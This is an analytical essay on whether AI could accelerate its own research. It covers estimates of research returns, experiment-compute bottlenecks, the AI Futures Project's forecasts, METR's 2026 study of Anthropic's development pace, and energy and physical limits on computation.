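Chan and colleagues rely mainly on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.7–2.1, 0.4–2.7 and 1.1–3.2, so the data from two of the three subfields are also compatible with progress that fades.

Averaged across the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency. Progress would then reach ten times today's pace after about 17 months. But the same equation makes progress infinite two months later, so it must break down by around then.

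The λ in this calculation looks too high. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Yet Chan and colleagues expect extra researchers to duplicate work and have trouble dividing it up. If r stayed at about 1.4 but λ were 0.6, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years instead of 17 months.

Growth in compute may explain the high value of r. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in each subfield. Those researchers' compute was also growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to extra researchers probably came from extra compute. Chan and colleagues accept that this would bias r upwards, as would methods such as the Transformer that help more at larger scale.

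Other problems could make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements after a model's initial training, including better tools for AI agents. They also measure progress by its effect on the number of researchers, although many mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one brilliant one.

Another problem is that these studies measure how much compute it takes to train a model, while the size of an AI workforce depends on how much it takes to run one. Nobody knows whether r is similar for the two. Economists have also tested this kind of equation mostly on industries that improve by a few per cent a year, while AI software already improves several-fold a year.

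### Experiments need chips as well as researchers

The main objection to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is that better software can multiply the number of automated researchers without adding to the chips they use for experiments.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in the equivalent of a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, if expert-level systems need no more computing power than today's. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers, and the equation with λ at 0.6 implies that going from 2,000 researchers to 20 million would speed up progress about 250-fold. A speedup that large is hard to believe, because all 20 million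 would have to share the chips that 2,000 people use for experiments now.

How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Suppose the historical r of about 1.4 reflects researchers and chips growing together, and that labour accounts for a fixed share of their combined effect. If only labour grows, r falls to 1.4 times that share. Labour's share would then have to be more than about 70% for r to stay above 1 and the loop to accelerate.

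Cunningham and colleagues explain how labour's share can be inferred from spending. A company that spends its money well matches each input's share of the budget to its share of the effect. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models, and another that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A labour share of one third would put r at just under 0.5, well below the threshold. If thinking and experiments are hard to substitute for each other, r falls further as AI labour becomes abundant, because there are fewer experiments for each unit of labour.

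The direct evidence is inconclusive. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace compute with labour. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms do not solve this problem by themselves. They reduce the compute needed for each experiment, but they also make the largest models more powerful, so the experiments needed to improve those models grow too.

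One reply is that experiments don't need to grow that much. Researchers already use tests on small models and scaling laws to predict how a method will perform in a much larger one, and a huge AI workforce could improve those predictions. But some methods behave differently at scale. For example, a test on a small model would have shown little of the Transformer's eventual advantage.

Another reply is that better researchers choose better experiments. If a company's best researcher gets four times as much out of each experiment as its median researcher, AI with equally good judgment could greatly speed up progress on the same chips. But the gain from matching the best person is limited, so a long acceleration would require AI's judgment to keep improving well beyond any human's. AI researchers could also concentrate on problems that take more thought and fewer chips, which today's companies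 may neglect because human researchers are scarce.

Better algorithms may not help until a company uses more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. Once algorithm quality matches training compute, improving the algorithms further doesn't raise capability until the company trains a larger model. An AI workforce could therefore discover much better algorithms that the company can't yet benefit from.

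Training also takes time. The longest runs currently last three months or more, but Chan and colleagues calculate that the third doubling of software would take less than three months. Companies could partly avoid the delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, though nobody knows how far that would work. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines in theory how the time between rounds of research affects such an explosion.

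### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model uses the loop to forecast when AI will reach milestones from Automated Coder to superintelligence. Its inputs are forecasts of the leading AI company's computing power and human workforce, estimates of how much AI already helps, and assumptions about how quickly AI improves. The model runs many simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and each simulation traces how far AI automates and speeds up AI software research. The project describes the model's link from research skill to general ability as very rough.

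The simulations begin with the automation of coding. The original version starts from METR's time-horizon trend, then moves the predicted arrival of an Automated Coder later to account for slower growth in compute and staff, and earlier to account for AI's help with research.

Two assumptions have an especially large effect on the date of this first milestone. One is the horizon an Automated Coder needs. In December, Eli Lifland's estimate was 125 years of human work at 80% success, while Daniel Kokotajlo's was three years. These estimates differ by more than five doublings, or nearly two years of progress at one doubling every four months.

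The other assumption concerns whether each doubling of the time horizon comes faster than the last, even without AI helping with the research. The AI Futures Project argues that doublings must eventually speed up, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. A physicist commenting on its website replied that an AI could be superhuman with a finite horizon, since no programmer does more than about ten years of pure programming in a career. He added that chess programs became far better than people without solving infinitely long puzzles. Kokotajlo accepted that one could reasonably assume steady doublings and a lower required horizon. With his other assumptions unchanged, steady doublings delayed his model's date for an Automated Coder by five years, to 2034, but adding a four-month doubling time brought it forward to 2030.

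The model next estimates how long it takes to get from an Automated Coder to a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also needs research taste, or judgment about which experiments to run. This stage is short if automated coding greatly speeds up research, AI's research taste is already good when it masters coding, and that taste improves quickly. Faster coding helps less and less over time because the company runs short of compute for experiments.

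In the last stage, AI does all the research and the feedback loop may accelerate. The AI Futures Project asks whether improvements in research taste alone would make each doubling of AI's research speed-up take less time than the last. The answer depends on how much more a top researcher gets out of each experiment than a median one, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

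With median values, taste alone isn't enough to make doublings faster, and each takes 20% longer than the one before. Doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. In 17%, they speed up at least as sharply as in the model behind *AI 2027*, where each took about two-thirds as long as the last. Progress can still be fast without this acceleration, because the company also keeps adding compute.

The new model predicted full automation of coding about five years later than the old one. About two of those years came from assuming a smaller AI speedup to research before AI can code as well as people. The old model had assumed that if AI doubled researchers' output, software would improve twice as fast forever, which ignored that new ideas get harder to find. Counting experiment compute as an input added about another year. Together, these two changes to the modeled feedback loop moved the forecast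 by about three years, which shows how sensitive such forecasts are to disputed assumptions.

Both forecasters adjusted the model's output. Lifland pushed his median date for an Automated Coder back by about a year and a half, to 2032, mainly because of data shortages and possible mistakes in the model. But he expected faster progress after that, and raised the chance of superintelligence within three years of an Automated Coder from the model's 43% to 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's contribution to designing and making chips.

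### The April and August revisions

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from 2032 to mid-2030. Both now estimated that the time horizon doubles about every four months, rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. Their medians for AI at the level of top experts (TED-AI) moved about a year and a half earlier.

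In August the AI Futures Project added two ways to date an Automated Coder that do not depend on time horizons. One extends the growth of the leading AI company's revenue to the level the forecaster would expect when coding is fully automated. The other, which the project prefers, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. In its simplest form,

uplift at time t = 1 + (uplift today − 1) × 2^(t/d)

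where d is the doubling time. The formula subtracts 1 because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The excess over 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table varies these estimates one at a time, starting in August 2026.

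| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |

The dates vary by less than two years, although the table's estimates of today's uplift range from 20% faster to four times as fast. This narrow spread is an advantage over time horizons, where forecasters' requirements differ by a factor of a hundred. The method still depends on uplift continuing to double at a steady rate, and on forecasters measuring uplift well enough to know that rate.

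The methods based on time horizons, revenue and uplift all gave similar dates, which struck Kokotajlo. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and all three use the model's projections of compute and staff. The team says it tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs but could have been biased unconsciously.

The August version also slowed progress after an Automated Coder. Software improvements now take effect only once the company has trained a model that uses them, which makes very fast explosions less likely. But early results from a new test of research taste led Lifland to assume that AI's taste improves about a tenth faster than he had thought. He also raised his estimate of the best researchers' advantage over the median from 3.7 times to 4.

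Overall, the August forecasts were slightly earlier than April's. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasters for this update, thought the model was overconfident. With his inputs, it gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he lowered to 60% and 80%. He also worried that the model leaves out steps in real research that must happen one after another, so he made a quarter of his simulations take at least six months to get from an Automated Coder to TED-AI. The project moved its dates earlier again in November.

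### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Forecasts of what happens after full automation are of little use for judging whether AI is accelerating its own progress now. To judge that, Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep speeding up if companies stopped adding people and chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It can begin before AI does all the research, and full automation does not guarantee it.

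Their condition multiplies the strength of three links in the loop:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

They estimate the return to research by comparing the growth of algorithmic efficiency with that of research effort, which includes staff and compute. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. For the last link, they estimate that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by e (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points on the ECI. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

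They then compare this threshold with the record at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still in doubt. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure is probably lower, because staff tend to overestimate the benefit and because research also needs compute, which higher productivity doesn't increase.

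The result is sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve 10x a year instead of 3x while research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point. The loop would then sustain itself if the gain were really fourfold, but not if it were twofold, which is only 4% a point.

An average over 16 points is also a poor guide to the latest models. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to be rising, since early language models gave researchers almost no help. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, for example, the recent effect would be about 17% a point, enough to pass even the original threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call their estimate "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

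Chan and colleagues draw on this calculation. They agree that AI's contribution has not reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably getting close. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years and say people should take seriously the possibility of full automation in that time. They call an intelligence explosion possible without giving it a probability. Their definition requires years of progress within months, which is much stricter than self-sustaining acceleration. AI's contribution could pass Cunningham and colleagues' threshold and progress could still take more than 13 years to become ten times faster, as in the example with r at 1.2.

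An acceleration could also stop soon after it starts. Suppose a company's computing costs come equally from two processes, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", because AI will help most where software can quickly check the results. It is easy to check whether a program runs faster, but finding out whether a new model design is better takes expensive experiments.

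For the same reason, AI could become much better at improving algorithms without improving as quickly at other work. The loop requires only the skills used in AI research. If those skills come from practice on problems with automatic checks, AI research could accelerate while progress in law or management continues at its old pace. This matters for forecasts that move directly from automated AI research to AI that outperforms experts in every field. The AI Futures Model includes that step, though only roughly. The best argument for the step is that an automated research workforce might discover ways for AI to learn from much less data, which would help in every field.

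Revenue creates a slower feedback loop that does not depend on software alone. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which make AI better. The AI Futures Project finds that the leading company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in training compute also adds roughly 15 points. A company that spent a fixed share of its revenue on compute could therefore sustain exponential growth from this loop alone, and any research done by AI would make growth faster than exponential. Some of the revenue growth came from customers catching up with what AI could already do, so each point probably adds less revenue than these figures suggest. The loop also runs only as fast as companies can build data centres and chip factories, and it must weaken once AI revenue makes up a large part of the economy.

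## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

Cunningham and colleagues had to estimate AI's contribution from published figures, because AI companies keep most data about their research private. But Anthropic let METR's staff study its internal data and interview its researchers from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and guessed that AI caused most of the increase. Outsiders can check little of the evidence, and other causes could explain part of the speed-up.

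### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

The commentator Zvi quotes METR's report at length in his newsletter, thezvi. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers, internal surveys, the amount of code staff wrote and spending on AI agents. It also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

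The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic therefore made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025, according to a passage of the report in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

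Based on all the evidence, METR's overall estimate is that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the METR staff on the project agree with this estimate, but some do not. Such a large change is surprising because it should require a remarkable increase in some input other than compute.

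The estimate depends heavily on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in late September, that there was no sign yet of AI progress accelerating. Zvi accepts that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged trend. Anthropic's documents for two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more and then at 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If Anthropic releases them, outside testers can check whether they are as far ahead as their AECI scores imply.

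METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. The 80% estimate therefore applies to October 2026, not to the whole year over which METR measured AECI growth.

METR also found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. Its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as more detailed data arrived, and it is not confident in this finding.

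### What the redactions hide

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* lists some of the missing material, including estimates of how much training had sped up, forecasts for future models and the analysis of several bottlenecks. Anthropic also removed the breakdown of progress into compute, data and algorithms.

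Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give competitors a "roadmap" for going faster. That reason is plausible, but readers are left with the AECI trend and have to trust METR for most of the rest. The 80% guess is the hardest to check, because doing so would require the missing breakdown.

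Even with the full evidence, METR's conclusion would cover only well-specified tasks. A German translation of its summary, in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, gives METR's reasons it might be wrong about the pace. METR could be overestimating the acceleration if it has given too little weight to causes other than AI, to AECI's focus on tasks with checkable answers, or to reasons Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be underestimating it if growth has recently sped up further, or if AECI misses some of the models' real-world effect.

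### Anthropic's own account

In September, Anthropic had said that it saw no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. This is closer to METR's view than it sounds. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the change, the speedup from AI alone is still less than twofold. It is about 1.7 times if the effects of the different causes are multiplied, or 1.8 times if they are added.

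Anthropic's public position then shifted. A few days before METR published, the company amended the filing for its planned sale of shares. In the amended filing, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already met that definition.

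METR also reviewed Anthropic's public risk report from August and found that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, though he finds it hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up research. He promised a report with the company's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

Anthropic has published another measure, the R&D Automation Index, which sorts Anthropic's research work by how much of it AI does. In September the company reported that Claude had "led" 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The index also can't be used to measure how much faster research goes, since work that Claude leads might otherwise have taken a person an hour or a month, or might not have been done at all.

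### From faster staff to faster progress

The largest estimates come from Anthropic's employees. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model reported in October that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers these polls very weak evidence because staff answered with little effort and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

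A multiple like 12 is also ambiguous. An employee might mean that one kind of task goes 12 times as fast, or that a day's work is worth 12 times as much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict definition for an earlier claim of fourfold productivity. Under it, AI would have to be as useful to the company as having its technical staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The essay calls a gain that large very unlikely.

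Even a true labour uplift shrinks twice on its way to overall progress. Software research also needs compute for experiments, and part of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which extra labour does not speed up. A simple formula combines the two effects:

overall speed-up = 1 + s × (U^w − 1)

Here U is the labour uplift, w is labour's share of the combined effect of labour and compute on research, and s is the share of earlier progress that came from better software. The table uses one third for w, in line with researchers' share of development costs, and 40% or 60% for s. Those two values of s correspond to algorithms improving 3x or 10x a year while training compute grows 5x a year.

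| Labour uplift | Software progress | Overall progress if s is 40% | Overall progress if s is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | 1.2x | 1.1x | 1.1x |
| 4x | 1.6x | 1.2x | 1.4x |
| 6x | 1.8x | 1.3x | 1.5x |
| 12x | 2.3x | 1.5x | 1.8x |

With these values, AI must make researchers 10 to 21 times as productive to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. METR's guess about AI's share therefore seems to imply a productivity gain about as large as the one in the polls METR distrusts. If labour's share is one half, AI needs to make researchers only 5 to 8 times as productive. AI could also help in ways the formula leaves out, such as by choosing better experiments or reducing the resources each one needs. Otherwise, METR has probably put AI's share too high.

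Other evidence points to smaller gains. METR's 2025 trial, described in a progress report that summer, found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on their own projects when they could use AI, although they felt faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the trial showed that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In a later survey listed in METR's *Featured Research*, 349 technical workers reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median factor of 1.4 to 2.

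In May, METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey used in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the level of risk.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, based his estimate on code output rather than surveys. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa applied several standard economic models to this figure, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. By the formula above, a twofold uplift would speed up overall progress by only 10–16%, so Kwa's minimum is compatible with a much smaller acceleration than METR's.

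The polls also offer another rough test of whether the research loop sustains itself. Reported productivity tripled between April, when staff gave the fourfold figure for Mythos Preview, and October. If Anthropic gained about 13 points on AECI over those six months, research labour grew by about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a self-sustaining loop needs about 15% per point, or about 7% if algorithms improve 10x a year. So even if the polls are right, AI's help may not yet be enough to keep progress accelerating without more staff and chips.

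### Other explanations for the speed-up

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic has now had the jump from reasoning training that OpenAI had in 2024. According to Epoch AI, the industry-wide speed-up of April 2024 roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. That speed-up was about 1.9-fold, the same as the one METR found at Anthropic. If Anthropic made the same change later, its speed-up could have happened without AI doing any of the research. METR's caveats about slow early growth and other causes in late 2025 fit this explanation.

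However, Anthropic's models already seem to have been improving at close to the industry's pace, if points on Anthropic's scale and Epoch AI's are worth about the same. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 this year, it put the earlier trend of its best models at about 13.6 AECI points a year. Epoch AI's figure for the industry is 14 or 15 points. Improving 1.9 times as fast would take Anthropic to about 26 points a year.

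A single jump also looks too small to explain a rate 1.9 times the old one. Anthropic placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old trend. A year at the old rate plus a jump of that size would give 19.4 points, or 1.4 times the old rate. Reaching 1.9 times would take about 12 points above the old trend, so the rest would have to come from later models, including the unreleased ones. A second change in training methods could have produced those remaining points, and the public evidence can't rule that out.

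According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it has become more expensive. Their economic model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. On this account, much of the acceleration comes from companies increasing their spending and other inputs faster than the returns on them fall.

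Training compute is only one of those inputs. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, points out in *Iron Makes Iron* that Anthropic also uses compute to run the AI that writes its code, designs experiments and generates training data. Every leading company has enormously increased this use of compute since METR's baseline period, and METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out that increase as a cause.

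Ball's point is consistent with METR's claim that AI is speeding up research, because AI does that work through agents. But it matters for whether the acceleration will last. Suppose Anthropic gets twice the progress by running ten times as many agents each year. That gain ends when the company can no longer afford the next tenfold increase. If better models instead do more research with the same chips, the acceleration can continue after spending levels off. The breakdown that Anthropic removed might have shown which is happening.

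Hiring is another possible cause. With labour's share at one third, doubling the pace of software research by hiring alone would take eight times as many researchers, so hiring is unlikely to explain the whole change. It could still add to the effect of more compute and better training methods. METR has seen the staff numbers, but they aren't public.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts the measurement. His Overcoming Bias post *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* lists benchmark saturation and companies optimising for the metrics among the possible explanations. Records of real work would be a good check, and OpenAI's show slower gains at high reliability than benchmarks suggest. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* notes that Anthropic has not published comparably detailed data. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the company's real research tasks show anything like the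 doubling on AECI.

### The AI Futures Project's November forecast

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues used its estimates to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. By their calculation, this was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. It was also far ahead of their own model. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November.

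Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. The whole group now expects one in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and used six methods to estimate the date. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

| Method | What it extends or assumes | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
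| Research taste | The recent pace of progress, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Self-reported uplift, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's published shares of automated research work | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | The extra uplift that each point brings, itself rising | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | A software feedback loop strong enough to explode | During 2027 |
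| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The research-taste method estimates when AI's research taste would reach the required level if the recent pace continued, without assuming that AI speeds up research any further. It gives two dates, which differ because only one calculation allows for uncertainty in the inputs.

The date based on uplift per ECI point depends on how much AI was helping a year ago. If staff reports are accurate, AI was already helping then, and the method gives December 2027. If AI made no meaningful difference then, the whole increase happened within a year, and the date moves up to July.

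The automation-level method's forecast depends on which curve is used. A straight line through the R&D Automation Index, from 1% in February to 26% in August, reaches 90% around the end of 2027. An S-curve through the same two points reaches 90% by early February 2027. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolates that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that the research will plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. But the last tenth of the work could include the decisions that are hardest to automate. A company that still needs people for those decisions would not have a Superhuman AI Researcher.

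Five of the six methods give dates in 2027, but they are far from independent. Most use METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, the company's ratings of its own work, or its employees' opinions, so an error in the AECI trend would affect several dates at once. The extrapolations also assume that a change at most about a year old will continue. METR's finding of no clear bottleneck gives some support for that assumption, but the finding covers only the period to about October 2027, and several of the dates fall at the end of that period or later.

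They also depend on progress on well-specified tasks producing good research judgment. Ball suspects that human researchers usually specify those tasks, following goals set by managers. A Superhuman AI Researcher would have to specify them as well. METR's interviews support Ball, since Anthropic's staff described AI as mainly an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

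The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, gives the best argument that judgment will not hold AI back for long. Within a few years, AI went from failing at simple sums to solving open mathematical problems, largely because software could check its answers. He thinks AI research is similar, and that a persistent worker who can connect ideas from neighbouring fields could make many gains. The comparison works well for making code faster or training cheaper, but less well for choosing a research direction, which software can't quickly check.

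The filtered model gives the earliest date and needs the most caution. It discards every simulation that does not match the 1.7-fold acceleration, which in August removed more than 96% of even Kokotajlo's simulations. The remaining simulations tend to have AI that already chooses experiments about as well as a median human researcher, so they reach the milestone within months. Also requiring a 1.2-fold acceleration in May gives later dates, because it implies slower growth than the other simulations typically have.

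The projection depends heavily on the figure assumed for May. If AI made progress 1.2 times as fast in May and 1.7 times as fast six months later, the amount above 1 doubled every 3.3 months. At that rate, AI would make progress 9.6 times as fast by November 2027. If the May figure was 1.4 instead, the result would be 3.1 times.

Filtering also treats a guess as a measurement. Suppose a forecaster trusted the August model and gave the 1.7-fold acceleration a 4% chance. If METR's finding were five times as likely with that acceleration as without it, the chance would rise to only 17%, and if it were 20 times as likely, to 45%. Lifland and colleagues instead concluded that their model had been wrong, which is reasonable after such a large surprise. But they could not establish why, and a model with an unknown fault may not give reliable dates even after they remove the runs that missed.

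The conclusion depends heavily on where in METR's uncertainty range the true figure falls. If Anthropic's pace has risen to 1.3 times its earlier level and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.2 times that level. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to raise it to between 1.15 and 1.3 times this year, so a result at the low end of METR's range would give him no reason to change his forecast.

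## How far physics and resources would let AI go

AI research can't keep accelerating forever, even if AI does all of it. Every computation uses energy, and no method can learn an unlimited amount from each one. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how far away these limits are by dividing the possible growth in effective compute into three parts:

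total room = gain from better software × gain from more efficient chips × gain from more chips and power

One rough estimate is that physics and resources would let AI advance by 23 orders of magnitude using energy collected on Earth. Chips and electricity could plausibly supply about four of those within 20 years. Software accounts for more than half of the total, but the evidence for that part is the weakest.

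### The minimum energy for a computation

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat,

E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. Ordinary computers erase bits all the time. When a circuit multiplies two numbers and keeps only the result, nobody can work out both original numbers from it, and the lost information leaves the chip as heat.

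Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts still use as a unit of AI computing power, uses about 12 million times as much energy per operation as Landauer's limit, the minimum needed to erase information. It draws 700 watts and performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so each operation takes 7 × 10^−13 joules. Turning two 16-bit numbers into one erases at least 16 bits. If intermediate steps raise the total to 20 bits, the limit is 6 × 10^−20 joules per operation.

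Forethought does a similar calculation for 8-bit numbers. It assumes that each operation erases 10 bits and that current hardware performs 10^13 operations per joule, and calculates that efficiency could improve three-millionfold. That is 6.5 orders of magnitude, which it rounds down to six.

### Why ordinary chips stop far short of it

Nearly all processors use a transistor technology called CMOS. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how energy-efficient it could become.

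One obstacle is thermal noise. A transistor holds a bit behind an energy barrier, and if that barrier were only as high as Landauer's minimum, the noise would flip the bit about half the time. If the barrier is n times as high, the chance falls to roughly 1 in 2^n. A barrier ten times the minimum gives a chance of about 1 in 1,000, which is far too high for a chip with 80 billion transistors and nearly two billion clock cycles a second. A barrier a hundred times the minimum gives about 1 in 10^30. Ho and colleagues therefore expect reliable storage to need 10 to 100 times Landauer's energy.

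An operation also involves many transistors. Even a very lean circuit for multiplying 4-bit numbers switches about 30 of them, and control circuits could raise the number to 3,000. Each time a transistor switches, it also charges a wire, and wires probably use more energy than transistors in modern chips. The energy needed to charge a wire depends on its length and on the square of the voltage. Cutting the voltage from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 would reduce that energy by a factor of 49, but at very low voltages a transistor's "on" and "off" currents become hard to tell apart.

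Combining these sources of energy use, Ho and colleagues estimate a limit of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. They assume that the energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits, so the limit for 16-bit operations is a sixteenth of that, or about 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation of uncertainty is a factor of five in either direction, so the range is about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

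The efficiency of AI chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, it would rise 207-fold in 21 years and reach its limit around 2043. This limit therefore matters little for a 10-year forecast but is important for a 20-year one.

Going further would require a different kind of chip. A reversible computer, for example, keeps enough information to run every step backwards, so it erases nothing and Landauer's limit doesn't apply. Ho and colleagues leave out reversible computing because it would require substantially redesigned devices.

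Energy also limits how cheap computing can become. In 2023 an H100 chip cost $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. Even if chips were free, the total cost would fall only 11-fold, and further savings would have to come from better efficiency or cheaper power.

### Ten or twenty years of construction

The International Energy Agency expects data centres' electricity use to rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, or about 3% of world demand, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency expects world demand for all uses to grow 3.6% a year from 28,200 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*.

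The table extends both forecasts beyond 2030 at the same rates and converts them to average power. The last column shows 30% of the world's electricity, the highest share Forethought considers possible for AI.

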